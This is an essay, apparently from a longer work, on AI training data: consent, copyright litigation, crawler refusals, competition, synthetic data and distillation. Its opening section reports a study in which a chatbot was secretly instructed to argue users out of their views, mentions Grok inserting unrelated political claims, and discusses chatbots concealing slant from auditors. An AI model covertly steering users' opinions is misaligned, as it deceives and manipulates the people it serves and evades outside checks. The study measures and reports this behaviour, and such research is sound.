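In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the fear that a company could quietly change its users' opinions. They had in mind an incident in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

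The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants could bring over a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the service. For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

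The eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), about a tenth of the 0.36 from the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have shifted 21 percent of votes and the covert arguments 1 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered an argument about basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen, which raised the share to 60 percent by the end. But people whose conversations gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so rarity was not the whole explanation. The arguments were also short, with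 a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade more people only by raising politics more often or arguing harder, and that either would make the effort easier to notice. Anyone can also ask a chatbot the same questions repeatedly and record when its answers change, without access to the developer's logs.

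They add that few people discuss politics with chatbots. In a sample from the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for advice on how to vote. On the researchers' own service, a similar share of conversations, about 0.7 percent, touched on the 2026 midterm elections. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's analysis of its private records, so the argument that developers have little influence depends partly on data that only a developer can check.

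This is a strong reply to the fear that a company could secretly turn its users into supporters of a cause. But the paper gives several reasons for caution. The instruction was mild, the model was not trained to be more persuasive, and participants knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion. The paper adds that even a small effect could decide a close election.

A side experiment shows that a chatbot's influence may be stronger when the conversation is already about the subject it slants. Before the main test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give some of them a more positive view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. The chatbot didn't have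 to wait for a chance to bring the subject up. Nor does it when somebody asks whether a medicine is safe, or which company treats its workers well, and that person may have no firm view to defend.

The main experiment also couldn't detect any slant that the ordinary chatbot already had. It compared an altered chatbot with an ordinary one, so such a slant would have influenced both groups and cancelled out. If a billion people get the same incomplete account of a subject, an experiment of this kind won't detect it unless some participants get their answers elsewhere.

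Personal data could matter more for concealment than for persuasion. A chatbot that remembers its users can give each of them a different answer, and only the developer has the records to compare those answers. An auditor who opens a new account sees only what the chatbot tells users it has no data on.

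## The consent objection

People can object to how a developer uses their work even if the developer learns nothing about them from it. Editors at the legal research service Westlaw write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in court opinions. Headnotes reveal no personal secrets, and any subscriber can read them. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, still sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for training a competing service on them, and won in a US appeals court in September 2026.

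Contributors of public, professional and impersonal work make four separate complaints. A remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

### Four complaints

Some contributors object that they shared their work for one purpose and a developer used it for another. Programmers who answered questions on Stack Overflow licensed their answers for anyone to reuse, even commercially, with credit. When the site agreed in May 2024 to supply its content to OpenAI, some of them tried to delete or overwrite their answers, and the site suspended accounts. They had already agreed to reuse, so they were objecting to a use they had not foreseen and to losing the credit the licence required.

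Website owners complain about crawling in much the same way. They used to let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) gives Cloudflare's figures for mid-2025, when Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent. OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 pages per visitor and Anthropic's 73,000. A crawler that collects training data isn't meant to send visitors, so the ratios are better evidence that the old exchange has ended than of how much each site lost.

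Another complaint is that companies changed their terms after people had contributed their data. Meta told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that it had trained on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT. Anthropic, which had not trained on consumer conversations by default, changed its terms in August 2025. It asked users whether to allow training, with the setting on by default, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who allowed it. The change covered only new or resumed conversations, so it gives less cause for complaint than Meta's use of old posts. The FTC had warned companies in February 2024 that quietly loosening their terms to train AI could be unfair or deceptive. A company can reasonably change its terms for the future, because users can leave, but leaving does not undo training on what they have already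 posted.

Some contributors object less to the change of purpose than to the result. An illustrator whose drawings help train an image generator may lose commissions to it. A human rival could have studied the same drawings, but would have needed years to learn from them and could fill only so many orders. Other contributors object to what the model is used for. OpenAI dropped the explicit ban on military use from its usage policies in January 2024, and a pacifist whose essays had helped train its models had no say in the decision. In March 2026 Ross told the appeals court that the US government relies heavily on AI models and that allowing training as fair use was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026), an argument that would give a pacifist a reason to refuse consent.

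The last complaint is that nobody can withdraw consent. Site owners tell crawlers what not to copy in a file called *robots.txt*, but the file has no effect on copies a developer already holds. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined a dataset drawn from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and respects robots.txt. Still, 353,000 of the sites had robots.txt files that refused Common Crawl's crawler by name, probably because the owners added the refusal after Common Crawl archived their pages.

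A developer can leave a document out of its next model, but reliably removing it from an existing one requires training again. Cheaper methods, known as *machine unlearning*, can leave traces of the document. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete models it had trained on users' pictures, but a regulator would hesitate to order the same for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and to which any one contributor had added almost nothing. Developers therefore have a reason to train on people's work before negotiating with them over its use.

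### Informed, voluntary and specific

EU data-protection law defines consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it as easily as they gave it. Medical ethics uses similar conditions. Although neither applies to a newspaper article or a poem, both offer a reasonable test of whether contributors have meaningfully agreed to training.

Few contributors are *informed*. The Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, surveyed about 13,500 members in 2024. Roughly three-quarters did not know whether developers had trained on their work, and about nine in ten thought that developers should ask permission. Writers who care about the subject were probably more likely to respond, but that can't explain why so many did not know. Disclosing all the training data would only partly help, because someone who posted a recipe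 in 2012 could not have foreseen today's chatbots, and developers collecting data today don't know what their models will do in five years.

Whether consent is voluntary depends on what someone would lose by refusing. People who can switch off training and keep using the same chatbot have a real choice, even if the company turns training on by default. A shop that finds its customers through Facebook has much less choice, which is why the CMA is investigating whether Meta's terms force businesses to hand over content from their own websites.

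Open-ended training has the most trouble meeting the *specific* condition, because its value to the developer is that the model can do things nobody listed in advance. Medical research offers a partial defence. People who give blood to a biobank often agree to future studies that nobody has yet designed, a practice called *broad consent*, and ethicists mostly accept it because a committee reviews each study. A developer could copy this by ruling out some uses, such as weapons or imitations of a named artist, and letting an outside body review the rest. Without that review, people who consent would have to trust the developer to decide which new uses are acceptable.

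### Data that reveals other people

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that even if a developer met every condition for consent with every contributor, it would still leave out people whom the data affects. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Viljoen separates the *vertical* relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the *horizontal* relations between that person and everyone who resembles them. Data law mostly regulates the vertical relation, but companies value data largely for the horizontal ones, since what they learn from one person lets them act on many others.

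In one of Viljoen's examples, a company gathers pictures of one man's tattoos, and immigration authorities use them to judge whether a different man with a similar tattoo belongs to a gang. The second man supplied no data, so nobody asked for his consent. Paying people for such pictures would make things worse for him, because more people would sell them. Viljoen concludes that democratic institutions should decide which uses of data are legitimate, since no set of individual agreements can represent everyone affected.

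The argument could seem to imply that people should have a veto whenever other people's data reveals something about them. But a trial of a heart drug reveals things about patients who never enrolled, and hardly anyone thinks they should be able to block it. Viljoen accepts that horizontal relations can do good, and objects to leaving the decision to a company and whoever signs up. Generative AI adds an awkward case, because an illustrator who happily licenses 200 drawings in a regional comic style also helps a model imitate every other artist who works in that style, including those who refused to license their work.

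A language is a clearer case, because nobody owns one alone. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked its community to record phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language. It collected more than 300 hours in about ten days and used them to build speech-recognition software. When an American company offered to pay for such recordings, Te Hiku refused. It wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that allows others to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. As a trusted local institution, Te Hiku could make that decision for the community, which no single speaker could have done.

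Te Hiku could control only the data it held. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech model trained partly on about 1,400 hours of Māori audio by the company's count, but did not identify the recordings. Te Hiku also had advantages such as a shared language, a common history and an organisation that already represented its speakers. Most contributors, including people who write product reviews, lack these advantages.

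### What website owners have refused

Website owners have meanwhile been refusing consent on their own. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three public collections of training text. It used archived copies from January 2016 to April 2024 to track what each site's robots.txt file and terms of service allowed.

Sites that refused at least one AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1 percent of the tokens in the collections in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and among the news sites in that group it rose from 3 to nearly 45 percent. Longpre and colleagues counted a site if it refused any one of several organisations, so no single developer would have lost that much by complying.

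Owners often sent conflicting signals. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the text in C4, one of the three collections, yet many of the same sites didn't restrict it in robots.txt. Most crawlers don't read terms of service. A robots.txt file sets rules for each crawler, not for each use of the data, so an owner who would accept search but not training has to know which company runs which crawler and keep the list current. Cloudflare has begun adding a line that states separate preferences for search, training and use in AI answers, according to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), but obeying any of these signals is voluntary.

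*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) extended the count to August and September 2025 for the million most popular websites. The two sets of figures measure different things, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

| Crawler | Refused, share of text on C4's largest sites, April 2024 | Refused, share of top million sites, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% | 10.6% |
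| Common Crawl | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Google, for AI | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Google, for search | 1.0% | 4.0% |

In 2024 website owners refused OpenAI's crawlers about twice as often as Anthropic's, perhaps because OpenAI was better known. The gap was small in the later, broader sample. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* describes earlier research that found a surge in such refusals followed by slower growth, along with a small but rising number of sites that invite AI crawlers.

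Some news sites block every AI crawler except that of the company that pays them, which suggests that they refuse the others because they want payment, not on principle. A site's owner also doesn't speak for the people who made its contents. Enze Liu and colleagues surveyed 182 professional artists for a 2025 study and found strong demand for ways to refuse crawlers, but many of the artists didn't know about robots.txt or couldn't edit it on the sites that hosted their portfolios.

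If developers honour these refusals, their training data is likely to contain a larger share of misinformation. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites kept their lists of unwelcome crawlers up to date, while most sites that spread misinformation did not. Refusal therefore has a downside for readers as well as developers.

### Training and copyright

The US copyright doctrine of *fair use* permits some uses of a work without the owner's agreement. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original. If a court rules that a developer's use was fair, the developer didn't need the author's consent, and the author may never have given it.

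In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on whether AI developers may train on copyrighted books without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training a chatbot on the books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm. But he rejected Alsup's comparison, reasoning that no schoolchild can produce countless competing works. He thought that training would often be unlawful if the resulting model flooded the market, a theory known as *market dilution*. Both rulings depended on the evidence in their own cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case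 Records* points out.

The judges disagreed about the developers' main reply to the consent objection, that learning from a work differs from copying it. Copyright has never stopped readers from picking up facts, techniques or a style, and a developer can fairly claim the same freedom. But developers make complete copies in order to train, and models sometimes reproduce their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and treated that as copying. In the same month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on, because the model did not store them. Both courts may have been right about the models before them. The reply also does not answer contributors who object to how the finished model is used, since a model that only learned from their work can still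 take work from them or be used to guide a missile.

In July 2026, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a judge new to the *Bartz* case, gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of a US copyright case and reports that the judge rejected arguments that the sum was too small. The settlement offers little to authors who wanted a choice, because it pays for pirated copies that Anthropic had already taken and does not change Alsup's view that a developer does not need an author's permission to train on a book it has bought.

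On 1 September 2026 the US Department of Justice asked the New York court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI to find that training is fair use. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, by the law professor Matthew Sag (2026), explains with general approval the department's argument that courts should consider the training of a model separately from any infringing text the model later produces. The department also called market dilution "deeply flawed", according to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026). The filing does not bind the judge.

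The *Ross* decision, the first by a US appeals court on training and fair use, came four weeks later. Ross's service answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which anyone can copy for free. To train it, a contractor wrote about 25,000 sample questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, with graded answers. Ross's customers never saw a headnote. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges thought this made little difference, since Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find law. Ross could have based its questions on ten million free opinions instead, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

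The Justice Department wanted the court in New York to judge training separately from what follows it. The judges in *Ross* considered what product the training served. Their approach could give different results for chatbots depending on the works used in training. A model trained on novels and used to draft office emails serves a different purpose from the novels, while a model trained on news reports and used to report the news comes close to what Ross did.

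The *Ross* judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, and courts in New York and California don't have to follow their decision. Lawyers still expect others to test the reasoning soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Rights holders welcomed the decision, which they think should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Dave Hansen disagrees in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), arguing that the court misapplied *merger*, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

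The EU lets commercial developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the rights, which for online works must be done in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. Its Recital 106, an explanatory passage, extends this requirement to any model sold in the EU, wherever it was trained. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, sees in the American filing exactly the situation the recital's drafters meant to prevent, in which a company could train in the United States on works that Europeans had reserved and then sell the model in Europe.

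An opt-out gives copyright owners more control than fair use does, but it treats silence as agreement. The law assumes that a poet who has never heard of the rule has given permission, while a newspaper with a legal department can reserve its rights on every page.

### The cost of asking

Developers often say that they could not ask everyone for consent. The three collections that Longpre and colleagues studied share about 10.1 million web domains. Contacting each domain's owner, at ten minutes apiece and $30 an hour, would cost about $51 million, which the richest developers could afford and most others could not. Many owners would not reply, and many who did would not hold the rights to what their users had written.

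The reply is weaker for books. Authors or publishers claimed 91 percent of the titles in the Anthropic settlement, which suggests that most owners can be found once there is money to collect. A developer might therefore ask permission to use books, music and news, where owners are organised, and need another rule for works whose owners are scattered.

A bigger worry is that small developers might not be able to pay. The Justice Department warned that "paid licensing" would leave US companies at a competitive disadvantage (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). It was concerned about foreign rivals, but the argument applies at least as well to small developers in the US. The Anthropic settlement cost about as much as the company spends on computing in two weeks, while the same bill would put a start-up out of business.

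Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts that Ross tried to license Westlaw's content and Thomson Reuters refused. Ross shut its service in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. Other young legal-research companies later supported Ross on appeal in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). The right to refuse that protects an illustrator from a giant company also let an established publisher keep out a newcomer.

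Refusals on the open web create the same conflict. Longpre and colleagues warn that these refusals shut out academic and non-commercial researchers along with the companies that provoked them. Website owners refused the nonprofit Common Crawl as often as they refused Anthropic. Radsch adds that developers mostly make deals with large publishers, particularly those most likely to sue, so licensing can also leave out small contributors.

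How much licensing harms newcomers depends on the form of payment. Suppose a library of books costs a flat $1.5 billion. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay 3 percent of its revenue, and one with $500 million would owe three times its revenue. If the owners instead charged every developer 3 percent of revenue, the smaller one would pay $15 million. Such a royalty removes most of the barrier to entry, provided owners have to offer it to everyone. Without that requirement, a private owner such as Thomson Reuters has no reason to offer it to a developer it competes with.

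### Bargaining as a group

One contributor's refusal has almost no effect, because the model would be nearly the same without their data. Publishers deciding whether to leave Google's AI answers face the same problem. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that people who produce information should negotiate as groups, much as workers do through unions.

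They argue that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because a copy costs almost nothing to make. Producers then earn a return only if something limits copying, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting what is useful. AI makes extraction easy, so Vincent and colleagues expect the gains to go to whoever has the most capital to act on information that everyone can see. They think making data open to all would not prevent this, because the richest firms could do the most with it. Journalists, researchers and artists would have less reason to produce anything new, and eventually the models would get worse too.

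Vincent and colleagues propose that contributors pool their data with a trusted representative, such as a guild, which would negotiate with developers over pay, permitted uses and reporting. Members would also try to stop developers from taking the data without negotiating. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to confirm that such groups don't break competition law, which normally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. They also ask researchers to develop better ways of measuring how much particular data adds to a model, because a guild needs those measurements to judge developers' offers.

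Collective bargaining could help with each of the four complaints. A guild of illustrators could forbid imitations of its members' styles, insist that new terms apply only to new work, or license drawings for a fixed number of years and for named models. Bargaining also partly addresses Viljoen's point, because a group can weigh effects on its members that no individual would consider. But it does not protect the man with the tattoo, who belongs to none of the groups that are negotiating.

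The main difficulty is leverage. Strikes give workers leverage because an employer needs their labor tomorrow, but developers already hold most of what contributors have published, and in the United States they may be entitled to train on it. A guild can withhold only what is new or still behind a paywall. Withholding that material may matter a good deal to a developer that needs current news or expert examples, and much less to one that wants old novels. Rulings that training is fair use weaken the guild's position, while rulings like *Ross* strengthen it.

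Groups can also abuse their power. Vincent and colleagues concede that collective action by producers could turn into a cartel, and a guild that charged every developer the same high fee would keep out the newcomers that competition authorities hope to see. They suggest that some pooled data could be free for everyone except the market leaders, identified in roughly the way the EU identifies very large platforms for stricter rules. Members would then give up income from small developers to keep the market open, and it is uncertain whether a guild of struggling illustrators would vote for that.

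## The reply that rivals can get the data they need

A guild of writers can bargain hard only if developers can't get suitable text elsewhere. Similarly, a data feedback loop protects a leading developer only if rivals can't find an equally good substitute for its records. Several lawyers and economists say that rivals can usually find one.

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), Abbott and Marar make the fullest case that rivals can get the data they need. Both work at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Alden Abbott restated the argument for the blog Truth on the Market in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026). In *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), Manne and Auer argued for the International Center for Law & Economics that ChatGPT's success undercut the usual fears about data. Business at OECD, which represents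 companies in the OECD's discussions, made much the same argument to the organisation's competition committee in June 2024.

### What counts as a barrier

Abbott and Marar treat the price of training data like the price of a factory, as a capital cost that a promising newcomer can cover with money from investors. They count a cost as an antitrust barrier to entry only if the delay it causes leaves consumers worse off than the proposed remedy would. If a few efficient firms already serve a market cheaply, consumers may lose nothing when another firm stays out.

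Manne and Auer think the idea of data as a barrier is confused. Firms use data to make products better or cheaper. If that shuts rivals out, so does every other improvement, and a firm would have to hold back to keep its competitors in business. This argument works well against a rule that would punish firms for learning from their customers, but less well against Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, in which the harm comes after the smaller firm gives up and the leader stops improving.

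Because data is nonrival, the defenders expect its owners to sell to small developers as well as large ones. Data brokers and sellers of synthetic data have entered the market to meet demand.

On this view, the quality of data matters more than its volume. Abbott and Marar argue, for example, that a facial recognition system for a large American city would do better with 100,000 varied faces than with a million faces of one race or gender. Abbott argues that an AI legal assistant needs statutes, cases and the law firm's own documents, while a factory's system needs readings from that factory's machines, and a collection of web searches supplies neither. Manne and Auer conclude that having the most data matters far less than having enough, because each addition eventually helps less than the last.

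Abbott and Marar add that AI lacks some of the features that tipped search and social media toward dominant firms. Each extra user adds to an AI firm's costs, and people don't choose a chatbot because their friends use it. Companies can also write applications that send each request to whichever model suits it, which makes switching easier, though Xu and colleagues' work on adaptation suggests that only some of what a company learns about one model carries over to the next.

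Abbott would therefore have authorities punish conduct such as exclusive contracts that cut rivals off from an indispensable input, purchases of promising rivals, collusion, and technical restrictions that block interoperability for no good reason. They would not punish a firm merely for being large or holding a lot of data. Abbott warns that heavier rules would fall hardest on small firms, which can't spread the cost of compliance over many customers.

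This position is closer to the authorities' practice than its tone suggests, since the open cases against Google and Meta all concern conduct. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Abbott wants evidence of harm before authorities intervene, because a mistaken intervention could keep a useful product from appearing. Stucke and Ezrachi worry more about intervening too late, because a market that has tipped toward one firm is hard to open to competition again.

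### Start-ups that began without user data

ChatGPT is the defenders' favourite evidence. When it appeared in 2022, Google and Meta had worked on AI for years and held far more data than OpenAI, and Meta arguably had the world's largest collection of real chats. Yet in April 2023, according to figures that Manne and Auer cite, ChatGPT had 206.7 million unique visitors and Google's Bard had 19.5 million. In image generation, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were similarly ahead of companies with enormous picture libraries. Earlier, Google had overtaken Yahoo despite having fewer users and less data, and TikTok had grown in competition with Instagram.

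The large platforms have done better since then, but the point still holds. Google is now among the leaders, and its Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users. But Anthropic, which never owned a search engine or a social network, also makes some of the strongest models available. Manne and Auer allowed for this in 2024, when they wrote that the most serious competition for OpenAI might come from the older platforms and that authorities should be careful not to stifle it.

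ChatGPT's rise shows that a company could build a good chatbot without logs from search or social media, but not that chatbot logs are useless for improving a chatbot. In 2022 nobody had a large store of chatbot logs, and today OpenAI has one. Manne and Auer themselves remark that somebody starting a travel business would learn more from a travel site's data than from Google's broad profiles. By the same reasoning, a start-up launching a chatbot today faces an incumbent with the relevant kind of data, whereas OpenAI faced no such incumbent.

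The market figures also support the defenders' case less than they claim. Abbott and Marar call the market "fiercely competitive", but they put ChatGPT's share of chatbot use at 61.3 percent in December 2025. Microsoft's Copilot, which runs on the same family of models, had another 12.6 percent. Their better evidence is that 17 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was 20 months old by then.

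Business at OECD counted more than 300 known foundation models, 120 of them released in about six months, and inferred that there were no meaningful barriers to entry. According to a footnote in its submission, some of the contributors thought entry was easy mainly for smaller models or in niche markets. Business at OECD also noted that nobody yet knew whether particular proprietary data would become indispensable.

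So the defenders' case depends on the substitutes, and there are four main ones.

### Open and permitted text

Abbott and Marar point to collections that anyone can download, such as Common Crawl, with data from 50 billion web pages, and the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. These collections are free, but most of the people whose writing they contain never agreed to its use. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes that copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of datasets such as the Pile. A newcomer that depends on one of these collections may lose access to it or risk a lawsuit by using it.

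The Common Pile was an attempt to do without unlicensed text. It gathers 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either in the public domain or under a licence that permits reuse. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, named Comma, and found that they performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which had a similar training budget but used unlicensed text.

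This shows that a developer can build a respectable model from permitted text alone. The developer would still be far behind the leading developers, since the Llama models in the comparison date from 2023 and were small even then. The supply of permitted text is also a problem, because 8 terabytes is roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering, at about four bytes per token, while leading models train on tens of trillions.

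Other languages have much less openly licensed text. Lukas Gienapp and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German, equal to about 1 percent of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3. They explain that republishing web text without consent infringes copyright, which affects open projects most. A developer that publishes its training data so that outsiders can check it therefore takes a legal risk that rivals avoid by keeping theirs secret.

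*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison because it trains the same small models on different datasets, so differences in scores come from the data. Two of the three permissively licensed collections, including the one behind Comma, produced lower-scoring models than every carefully curated collection of mixed or unspecified licence, at every scale. The exception was the third, MixtureVitae, which relies less on web pages. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on it for 300 billion tokens scored almost the same as one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages chosen for educational value.

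| Test | MixtureVitae (permissive licences) | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| CommonSenseQA, everyday reasoning | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Average of the nine other tests | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Average of all eleven (calculated from the rows above) | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Models trained on MixtureVitae did far better on two tests where practice with instructions and questions helps, and a little worse on everything else. A well-chosen mixture seems to have made up for a poorer supply of text. This supports the defenders' claim that quality matters more than volume, but only for models about a thousandth the size of the largest.

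### Licences, and who can afford them

A developer that wants better text than this can buy it. Abbott and Marar report that, among independent developers, Anthropic had raised $5 billion by March 2024, Mistral $553 million, Cohere $435 million and AI21 Labs $321 million. A single licence at the $60 million that Radsch reports for Reddit's posts would have cost Anthropic about 1 percent of what it had raised, Cohere 14 percent and AI21 almost 19 percent. A model needs many sources, and the developer also has to pay for chips and staff. A university laboratory can't raise money on this scale.

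Abbott and Marar reply that a high price does not in itself prevent rivals from getting data. But the economics they cite says that capital costs are no barrier only if capital markets work efficiently and without high levels of uncertainty. Few investments are as uncertain as a new AI laboratory, so this condition probably fails for many of the firms the argument is about.

The money to buy data also tends to come from the incumbents. Business at OECD says that start-ups such as Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral all relied on investments and partnerships to enter the market, and Microsoft had put almost $14 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2024. So a newcomer can often buy its data, but may have to get the money from a competitor.

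Abbott also defends exclusive licences, arguing that the promise of exclusivity can persuade an owner to offer data it would otherwise keep, and can pay for cleaning and labelling it. This is plausible for an archive nobody has yet digitised, but less so for expert-written tasks, which are already sold without exclusivity at a much lower price.

### Synthetic data and model collapse

A developer that uses a strong model to rephrase documents or write exercises must then discard the bad outputs. It can test code by running it. It might have a second model grade an essay, but that is a much weaker check. The remaining outputs go into the training set, usually alongside human text.

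Training on artificial data can work very well. Abbott and Marar cite MIT researchers who trained an image model entirely on artificial pictures and got better results than others had from real pictures with the same captions. But the captions were real, and the program that generated the pictures had itself been trained on real ones.

The known danger is *model collapse*, which happens when models train on the output of earlier models, generation after generation. The output loses uncommon material first and eventually converges on a narrow range around the average. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the problem in *Nature* in 2024 and showed that it happens even under nearly ideal conditions.

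A simple case shows why. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model reproduces such proportions perfectly. It writes 1,000 documents, and the next model trains on those alone. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and if that happens, no later model in the chain will ever have heard of it. If some of the documents do mention it, the next generation takes the same gamble again. More generally, take the chance that two documents picked at random differ over whether they mention the disease. If each generation trains on n documents, that measure of variety shrinks on average to

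(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

of its original value after k generations. With n = 1,000, about 90 percent is left after 100 generations. Chance alone therefore does its damage slowly, and larger samples slow it further. Real models deteriorate faster because they also make mistakes and prefer common phrasings, and each generation learns those habits from the one before.

A developer can prevent the worst of this by keeping the original documents in the mixture, so that the disease never drops out of the training set. It can also test the output against something outside the model, for example by running a program. Collapse is therefore a risk of careless repetition, not of synthetic data as such. Abbott and Marar make roughly this point when they predict that the techniques will improve. The first method still requires a supply of real text. The second works best in mathematics and programming, where answers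 are easy to check, and worst for subjects such as how people speak or what they want.

The harder problem for a newcomer is getting a strong model to write the exercises. A leading developer can use its own best model, while everyone else has to use a weaker one or another developer's.

### Learning from a stronger model

Borrowing in this way is called *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers.

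If the developer also has the teacher's parameters, it can copy more than the answers. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give a probability of 95 percent to Canberra and 4 percent to Sydney. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ p(w) ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for each possible next word w and q(w) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two match, so the student learns which wrong answers are tempting as well as which answer is right. A customer who reaches a model over the internet normally sees only the text, so it needs more examples to learn as much.

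A company can keep its usage data and expert-written examples secret, but it has to show its answers to customers, and those answers reflect much of what the company learned. By training on them, a rival can in effect buy the benefit of the data cheaply without seeing it. Researchers trained the chatbot Koala for under $100, partly on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and shared online.

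OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. Distillation is not otherwise illegal in itself, and the terms are hard to enforce against a developer that opens many accounts or collects answers that other people have published. Meta has been more open to distillation. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recommended the largest Llama model for distilling smaller ones, although Meta's licence has special conditions for companies with more than 700 million users.

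On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

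The answer affects one of the defenders' best examples, DeepSeek. Abbott and Marar attribute its low costs to clever engineering, such as storing the model's parameters in fewer bits and passing less data between chips. That engineering is real, and DeepSeek published enough for others to copy it. But if the American official is right, DeepSeek also got some of its ability from the companies it was catching up with. The same would be true, indirectly, of Cursor, which built its Composer 2.5 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

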